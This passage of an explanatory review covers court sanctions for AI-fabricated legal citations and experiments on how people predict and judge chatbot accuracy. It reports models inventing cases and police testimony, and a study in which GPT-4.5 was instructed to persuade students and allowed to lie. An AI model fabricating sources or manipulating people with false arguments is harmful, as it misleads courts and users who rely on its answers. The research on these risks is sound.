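The legal data company Vaquill analysed the entries available on 12 October 2026. Of the 1,492 in the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by that date. Most entries do not record which tool was responsible. ChatGPT is the most common in those that do, but between 30 and 40 list a product made for lawyers.

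Those products do search a database of real cases, then give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Still, tests published in 2025 found false or unsupported content in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer can therefore be right that such a tool consults a database and still end up with a false citation. Invented cases are also no longer the only common problem. In 933 of the 2,203 matters Demir counted, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that searching for the case's name will not reveal.

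### Sanctions and rules

Fines are usually modest. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers listed a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, and 116 listed a professional sanction. The largest sum was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up. In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

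Courts tend to punish lawyers more for how they respond than for the original error. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also wrote that an early admission and apology might have reduced the penalty.

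The stakes in some cases are much higher than the fines suggest. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony.

American judges have issued more than 100 orders about AI, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Lin objects that some orders issued after Mata's case regulate "AI use" in general, when the danger is invented sources. A lawyer can comply with a disclosure order and still cite a case that doesn't exist.

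Newer rules come closer to what Lin recommends. Florida now requires people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. In June 2026, Texas gave preliminary approval to a rule that makes anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers but had not adopted it by October. The Fifth Circuit considered a special certificate for AI use and decided against it. These rules mostly spell out what Castel thought lawyers already had to do.

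### Ignorance, haste or rising use

After Mata's case, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to protect other lawyers from the same mistake, an expectation he later called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The ignorance Schwartz described is still a good explanation for many people who represent themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several American courts that found such people unaware that AI can invent cases. Some filers may not even know they are using a language model. Social Science Space, a website about research, notes that the proofreading program Grammarly is among the tools on Charlotin's list.

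Ignorance of the risk is a much weaker explanation for lawyers' mistakes in 2026. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer whose filing contained invented quotations. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. He knew about the general risk but still did not open the decisions.

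Liu and colleagues found that lawyers who have to explain fake citations often say they lacked time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which one of three lawyers responsible for a brief with fake authorities said he had received it at the last minute. The court spared him the $3,000 sanctions it imposed on the other two. But haste is also an excuse, and lawyers were busy long before chatbots existed. It can explain an increase in fake citations only in combination with a tool that invents cases, which end up in briefs when lawyers skip a check.

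Many filers also lack the means to check their citations. The United States has no complete free database of its case law, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a query. Canada has a free one, CanLII, and a tribunal there remarked that a simple CanLII search is enough to find out whether a case exists.

More people are using AI. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who had used it to look up an answer rose from 51% in *AI Uses* to 60% in *AI Usage* (2026). Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Both increases are far smaller than the fifteenfold rise in lawyers' cases between 2024 and 2025. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people, and courts and opponents have surely become better at spotting its mistakes. Delay also matters, because a court may rule on a false citation many months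 after the filing.

The models have also contributed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were fake, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has a 17% chance of containing at least one such error at the GPT-4o rate and a 64% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. A lawyer who checked citations as carelessly in 2025 as in 2024 could therefore have filed more fake ones.

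The number of cases on Charlotin's list depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how often those drafts contain a false citation, how often the filer misses it, and how often a court notices and says so. Ignorance, haste and lack of access all affect how often the filer misses it, so it is impossible to tell from the total how much each contributes.

Researchers could measure most of these quantities separately. They could check every citation in a random sample of filings each month, whether or not anyone had complained, which would remove the effect of better detection. They could also survey filers anonymously to find out how many use AI and whether they know it can invent cases. Dividing the number of filings with false citations by the number drafted with AI would show whether people are becoming more careful.

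Separating ignorance from haste and lack of access would take an experiment. A court with electronic filing could randomly choose some filers to see a warning that chatbots invent cases, and others to get a free automatic check that marks every citation it cannot find. The warning should prevent many errors if most come from ignorance, but few if most come from haste or lack of access, in which case the automatic check should prevent many more. Another group could get free use of a full case database but no automatic check. This would help distinguish lack of access from haste, because the database would help people who want to verify a citation and cannot, but not those who never try.

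## Experiments on predicting AI success from human difficulty

Users rarely have time to check everything a chatbot writes, so they have to guess which answers are probably right. One guide is how hard the task would be for a person. Someone who sees a model solve a difficult integral may stop checking its addition, because people who can integrate can usually add. Researchers use the term "human projection" for the assumption that tasks that are easy or hard for people are also easy or hard for AI systems. Several experiments have measured how strongly people project, and whether this leads them to use AI for the wrong tasks.

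### The consultants and the jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after an introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks about developing and launching a product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

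Other consultants got a business problem that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. The researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4, according to businessdatasolutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment.

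Because the researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 would fail, the result does not show how often consultants meet such problems at work. The scores also do not show why the consultants went wrong. They may have expected GPT-4 to solve the problem because it seemed no harder than the others, or they may have accepted a plausible answer without thinking about the model's abilities. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to ask people what they expect.

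### Guessing how ChatGPT does at mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They first had adults recruited online answer the problems, and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

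ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and the average person answered 67% correctly. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those that almost everyone solved to those that most adults failed. The number of people who failed a problem was therefore almost useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would fail it.

Next, 911 new participants each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small bonus for accuracy. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

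On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But their estimates ranged from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest. When a problem was 10 percentage points harder for humans, participants' confidence in ChatGPT dropped by 3.2 points (a slope of −0.32), although its actual success rate hardly changed. As a result, they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. In the terms used earlier, they had excellent calibration but poor discrimination.

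The corresponding drop in predictions for human performers was 6.5 points (a slope of −0.65). It should have been 10, because a problem's difficulty is defined as the share of people who fail it. So participants relied on human difficulty too little when judging humans and too much when judging ChatGPT.

The two slopes may differ because participants projected human difficulty fully onto AI but imagined a person who is very good at mathematics, rather than because they projected only half of it. Dreyfuss and Raux offer some evidence for this. They looked at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about human performers and found a slope of −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT.

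### What people infer from one answer

Projection also affects what people learn from watching a model succeed or fail. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 90% and 20%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem (10% against 1%), so failing one is strong evidence that an unknown student is weak. Failing a hard problem is much weaker evidence, since the weak student is only twice as likely to fail it (80% against 40%). The strong student is three times as likely to solve a hard problem, so solving one is evidence of strength, but solving an easy one is very little evidence.

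This reasoning works if one underlying ability explains performance on every problem, as school tests assume. Dreyfuss and Raux add a single number, λ, for how far people apply human difficulty to AI:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

A person judges the AI by its own record at λ = 0 and entirely by human standards at λ = 1. ChatGPT 3.5's errors were spread evenly across easy and hard problems, so failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

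Participants saw a failure on an easy problem as a worse sign than a failure on a hard one. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its answer to another problem, and then revised their estimate. The regression results imply that a success raised the estimate by about 13 points more if it was on one of the hardest problems than if it was on one of the easiest. Difficulty had a considerably smaller effect for failures, which lowered the estimate by about 5 points more on the easiest problems than on the hardest.

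*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests why this kind of inference goes wrong. People rely on certain abilities, such as common sense and awareness of their own errors, across many tasks. AI models can succeed at some of the same tasks without those abilities, so their success on one task need not carry over to another. On this view, a model may do a calculation correctly without having the general numeracy that the same calculation would show in a person.

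Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. A typical user doesn't know which tasks resemble the model's training data, and judging the model as if it were a person provides a starting point. Learning about each task separately would avoid projection's errors but take much longer. Whether the time saved is worth the errors depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for the model match those that are hard for people.

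### Sixty decisions about whom to trust

People might abandon projection once they have seen enough of a model's work. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with a game in which participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw whether the one they chose succeeded. Half the problems were grade-school level and half were high-school level. Humans succeeded on 78% of the grade-school problems but only 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each.

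At the end, each participant chose, for each kind of problem, whether the AI or humans would answer ten more. The best choice was to give the AI the high-school problems and humans the rest, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. The expected score was 13.2 if the AI answered everything and 10.1 if humans did.

A person who projects fully cannot settle on the best choice, because they assume that an AI that beats humans at the hard problems has more ability and should also beat them at the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, full projection always leads people to use AI for both kinds of problem or for neither. It also delays adoption while the AI still seems worse than people overall, and then leads people to use it for too much.

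Half of the participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The others saw a neutral "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%.

These percentages come from only 59 and 58 people, so the gap in over-adoption was 20 people against 9. In an earlier round with 309 participants, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. That round's instructions did not identify which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level, and many participants seem to have misjudged which were harder for people.

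The neutral presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI, but lower trust alone does not seem to explain the difference in over-adoption, which remained when the analysis took those expectations into account. By the end, black-box participants' estimates for easy and hard problems were also unrelated, as one would expect if they had stopped inferring one from the other. Still, most people even in the Morgan group found the best choice after 60 rounds, so the experiment is better evidence that projection slows learning than that it prevents it.

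### A chatbot for parents

Most questions to chatbots lack the clear order of difficulty that mathematics problems have, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a user's question with a list of prepared ones and returns the stored, staff-checked answer to the closest match. This is much like how 45% of Americans in the Searchlight survey thought chatbots in general work. When Dewey fails, it is usually because it has matched the user's question to the wrong prepared one.

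Some useless answers look more forgivable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on whether to put the seat in the front or the back is useless, but a distracted person might give it. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers picked five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same thing in different words and got useless answers. Other parents had rated the two answers as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

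The 905 participants, all parents or people expecting or planning to have children, saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that were understandable, and half saw strange ones. The strange ones caused an 80% larger drop in participants' estimates of the chance that Dewey would answer a random question correctly, and a 75% larger drop in trust. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. After understandable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after strange ones.

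Over the next three weeks, 3.3% and 1.3% of the two groups used Dewey, or about 15 and 6 people. That is too few people to conclude much about lasting behaviour, and participants had watched other people's conversations instead of asking their own questions. The difference in which link participants chose is more reliable. It also suggests that projection can make people give up on a useful tool, because most of Dewey's answers were good.

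In an interview for Zaino's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could give extra weight in training to avoiding the mistakes that most damage trust, instead of only maximizing the number of good answers. This might keep people from abandoning a good chatbot, but it could also leave a bad one with mostly reasonable-looking mistakes, which are harder to notice.

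### Why a better model can do worse in use

A developer usually tests a model on a fixed set of questions, but users choose what to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that a test should take this choice into account. They write a model's ordinary test score as

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer to it. The term t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the share of the test that consists of question x. For performance in use, they replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of users' questions that consists of x:

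Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The new term depends on the model because users see some of its answers and use them to decide what else to trust it with. Vafa and colleagues use the name "human generalization function" for the rule by which people go from the answers they have seen to beliefs about how the model will do on other questions.

The paper illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. On a test with 100 questions of each of the three types, the weaker model scores 33% and the stronger one 67%.

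Users soon notice that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so they give it just the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. They see the stronger model do multivariable calculus, so they trust it with all 300 questions, and it gets 200 (67%) right. A third of the answers they rely on from the stronger model are therefore wrong, even though it does at least as well as the weaker model on every question.

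The stronger model gives those users 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones. They gain if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, which is probably not the case if they are calculating doses of medicine. They would have lost nothing by using the stronger model only for arithmetic, so any loss comes from the mismatch between the model and their expectations.

To study how people generalize from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, history, arithmetic and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that an algorithm predicted would change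 people's estimates. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones.

A small language model called BERT could predict whether people would change their estimates of an AI model's performance. Its input was a pair of questions and whether the AI model had answered one of them correctly. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT would rank the first as more likely to change them about 81% of the time. For instance, a wrong answer in chemistry made people doubt a model on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy did not raise their confidence in its arithmetic.

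Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to compare eight models. A model's score rose with confidence in its right answers and doubt about its wrong ones, and the researchers varied how much the wrong answers counted. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who rely on a model when they are at least 50% sure. It had the worst score, 0.379, for users who need to be 99% sure, while the small model Alpaca scored 0.392.

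The ranking supports the idea that stronger models can create false confidence, but the scores at the strict setting all lie within about 0.01 of each other. These scores depend almost entirely on how much people would doubt the wrong answers, and for both GPT-4 and Alpaca they correspond to an average confidence in wrong answers of a little over 60%. The estimates also rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions about people, who never chose a task for a real model. The hypothetical example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these data are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

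### An experiment with diagrams

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not confirm their expectation that mistakes on easy tasks would put people off AI more than mistakes on hard ones. That difference would be expected if people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI.

Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or another complication. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on eight new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed half the time should be willing to pay up to 25 cents per diagram.

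Seeing more errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a gap that could well be due to chance (p = 0.161).

The result is less of a contradiction than it first appears. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about five cents, but two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. Errors on easy tasks could have had as large an effect without being detected. Anthis and colleagues also did not test surprising successes, for which Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment had found an effect of difficulty about twice as strong as for failures.

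| Experiment | What participants saw | What they did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux, mathematics | One failure by ChatGPT, on an easy or a hard problem | Estimated its chance on a different, hard problem | Estimate fell about 5 points more after the easy failure |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting | Three useful answers, then two useless ones | Chose the chatbot or articles | 39% chose the chatbot after strange errors, 49% after understandable ones |
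| Anthis and colleagues, diagrams | Ten attempts with one, three or five errors | Bid to use the tool on eight new diagrams | Average bids of 23 and 25 cents, no significant difference |

The designs also differ in how much participants could learn. Participants who saw ChatGPT fail one mathematics problem learned little about it, so they had to rely on assumptions. The diagrams came in rough order of difficulty and participants saw a summary at the end, so they could fairly easily notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. For example, people use calculators to add even though they don't expect them to hold a conversation.

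Averaging the bids could also have hidden an effect of clear patterns. A participant who had learned that the tool failed only on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average about the same. Participants also wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams, so their bids depended partly on their confidence in themselves.

People's beliefs may also differ from what they will pay. In the same experiment, errors on easy tasks did significantly lower participants' general expectations of AI, measured by a questionnaire before and after. But the parents in the Dewey experiment changed their choices as well as their beliefs, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

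People may also be getting used to AI that fails at simple things. Anthis and colleagues found that five errors on easy diagrams lowered bids more than five on hard ones among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but not among those who do so more often. This fits the idea that familiarity weakens projection, but the researchers found the pattern only after their main test had failed. Repeating the mathematics experiment today, with the same problems and questions, would better test whether people have changed.

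### How current models fail at easy tasks

The models in the early experiments, including ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Alpaca, are obsolete, so their results are not a sound basis for choosing a chatbot in late 2026. The findings about people may last longer, but judging AI by human difficulty misleads people only if the tasks that are hard for models still differ from those that are hard for humans.

AI models tend to do better on the kinds of question that people find harder, at least on questions that researchers wrote to expose the difference. The reversal between mathematics and pictures that Kelly and colleagues found in November 2026 also appears across 19 finer categories of question, where human and model success rates had a correlation of −0.64 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 exactly opposite rankings). People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.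 Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

Human difficulty was useless for predicting ChatGPT 3.5's success on school mathematics, where the model tended to do better on questions that people found harder. Human difficulty did not help even among the questions that people found easy, where the models got 89% right when all four human raters had solved the question and 93% when only three had.

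The top five models answered such questions correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Scores fell when a model had to give sixteen correct answers across the four versions of a question. The best score was then 92.4%, from GPT-6.2 Astra, and the worst was 18.6%, from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it, which excludes the many easy questions that every model gets right. This selection may also exaggerate the negative correlation. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished writing the questions, so the failures are not limited to the models used for selection.

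About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. In 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question, such as a well-known riddle, and overlooked a detail that the researchers had changed. People who know the riddle would find this mistake baffling, though someone in a hurry might well make it.

Giving a model more time to reason helps much more with some of these failures than with others. Gemini 4 Carbon passed the strict test of sixteen correct answers on 55.1% of the mathematical and rule-following questions with little reasoning, and on 97.5% with a lot. On pictures, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Rabanser and colleagues (2026), cited by Kelly and colleagues, report that agents' consistency is improving more slowly than their accuracy.

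### Why an average says little about one answer

GPT-6.2 Astra had a success rate of 97.8%, and nearly all its errors came from questions it got wrong repeatedly. Over four tries, it got 97.9% of the questions right at least once and 97.5% right every time, so about 2% of the questions were wrong on every try. The risk of error was therefore not 2.2% on each question. A user who asks one of the questions the model fails will almost certainly get a wrong answer, even after asking again.

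Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent. It got 83.6% of the questions right at least once in four tries, but only 52.6% right on all four. Users of this weaker model can find many errors by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) gives a mathematical account of why averages mislead. He describes an AI model that has mastered some tasks and has to estimate the answers to the tasks in between from the nearest mastered ones. The wider the gap between mastered tasks, the less reliable the estimate in the middle.

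Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is unsafe, an inspector who averages the spans will approve a bridge that a walker should avoid. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Bus passengers experience it too, because more of them arrive during the long gaps between buses than during the short ones.

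In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the pylons at random points on it, with an average of λ per unit of length (a different λ from the one for projection). The true answer drifts randomly from one task to the next. For a task at position x between pylons at a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at a pylon and largest halfway between two. In the middle of a 2-metre span it is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, and in the middle of an 8-metre span it is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, four times as much. If pylons are placed randomly, the average span is 1/λ, but the span containing a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what a user would calculate from the average span.

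Better models have more pylons. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans in the example to 1 metre and 4 metres, and errors become smaller everywhere. But a walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain how average scores can improve while surprising failures continue.

Gans's account contains no data, and its central assumption, that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, is questionable. In practice, people ask some questions far more often than others, and the training data probably covers common questions best. People who ask common questions would therefore encounter fewer long spans than the model implies. The paradox is more relevant to people with unusual questions, such as a lawyer with an obscure point of law.

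Gans also shows how much a user gains from knowing where a model is reliable. A user who doesn't know this has to use the model for everything or not at all. One who does can use it only for the tasks it handles reliably, and so can benefit even from a model that would be too unreliable to use for everything. Learning where a model is reliable by trial and error is slow when there are many kinds of task, and people who assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do start with the wrong expectations. The wording of an answer is another possible clue, and users already have it, but it helps only if models write differently when they are wrong.

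## Experiments on judging an answer by how it reads

Someone who cannot check an answer can still judge it by how it reads. A hesitant explanation, or one that skips a step, might be a sign that the answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers can learn this way. They showed 301 Americans a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which the participants never saw.

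### What the model knows and what readers can tell

The researchers measured the model's confidence from its internal probabilities, not from what it wrote. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and scaled them to add up to 100%. For trivia questions, which have no fixed options, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

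GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. All three models are now obsolete. In the first experiment, 122 participants each judged 40 answers that came with ordinary explanations.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into groups by level of confidence. In each group, they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averaged these differences:

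calibration error = Σ (n / N) · |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of estimates in a group and N is the total number of estimates. Suppose someone is 90% sure of 30 answers, of which 18 (60%) are right, and 50% sure of 10 answers, of which 5 are right. The error is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 0 = 22.5 percentage points.

The discrimination score is how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

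GPT-3.5's own confidence had a calibration error of 10.4 points, compared with 26.4 points for people who read its explanations, who were mostly overconfident. Its discrimination score was 0.75, compared with 0.59 for the readers. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. With GPT-4o mini, readers were almost as well calibrated as the model (16.5 points against 14.1), but their discrimination was no better than with GPT-3.5. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not noticeably better at judging the answers.

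The choice of questions may exaggerate readers' overconfidence. The researchers chose many questions that the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But PaLM 2 was right about half the time in both sets, and its readers were overconfident too. The choice of questions also cannot easily explain the discrimination gap, because the model and its readers judged the same answers.

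### Longer explanations and more honest ones

In the second experiment, the researchers showed 179 other participants responses in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

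The expressions of doubt strongly affected readers, who understood them as intended. This suggested a remedy of matching the model's wording to its confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to match, without showing anyone a full set of matched explanations. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

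| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error (points) | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error (points) | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error (points) | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
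| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording narrowed both gaps for every model. The measured improvement is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure it. GPT-3.5's discrimination score, averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, was 0.65, still better than 0.59. Another experiment, with 81 people and different phrases for expressing doubt, gave similar results.

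Making a model sound unsure can also change which answer its explanation supports. In one example about two colliding carts, the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to express doubt about a correct answer, and its short explanation ended by supporting a wrong one.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because people who knew that an answer was doubtful still did not know a better one. In the multiple-choice tests, participants answered each question themselves after seeing the model's reply. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%.

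### Tests since then

Later experiments suggest that readers still find wrong answers hard to spot, though none tested a current model while varying only the length of the explanation. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users one scripted answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

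On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. The two versions had almost the same style, so only someone who knew the subject could tell them apart. The researchers also labeled some answers as high or low confidence, regardless of whether they were right. Participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so a meaningless label affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

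Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and some products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had answered. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether it was right.

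| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that showing the reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. People shown arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

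Explanations may increase people's confidence more than their understanding of a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

A chatbot can also answer back when a reader has doubts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students argue about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that is no longer available. In one experiment with 420 students, the model argued for either the right answers to four questions or the wrong answers to all four. It then tried to talk each student out of a correct answer. On average, students had been 95% sure of that answer.

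When students never learned the correct answers, 48% gave in to the model that had always been wrong and 38% to the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. When they learned the correct answer after each question, 21% gave in to the wrong model and 67% to the right one. So students needed feedback to learn whether to trust the model, and reading its arguments was not enough. The arguments were still persuasive, since the model changed 42% of students' minds in conversation, compared with 17% for a message that only stated its answer.

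This was a harsh test, because the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to persuade people and allowed it to lie. On the first question of two earlier experiments, which students felt sure about, the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right, but only 57% when it was wrong. It was no more persuasive when right than when wrong on the questions students were least sure about, which are the ones people are most likely to bring to a chatbot.

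### Teaching people where a model fails

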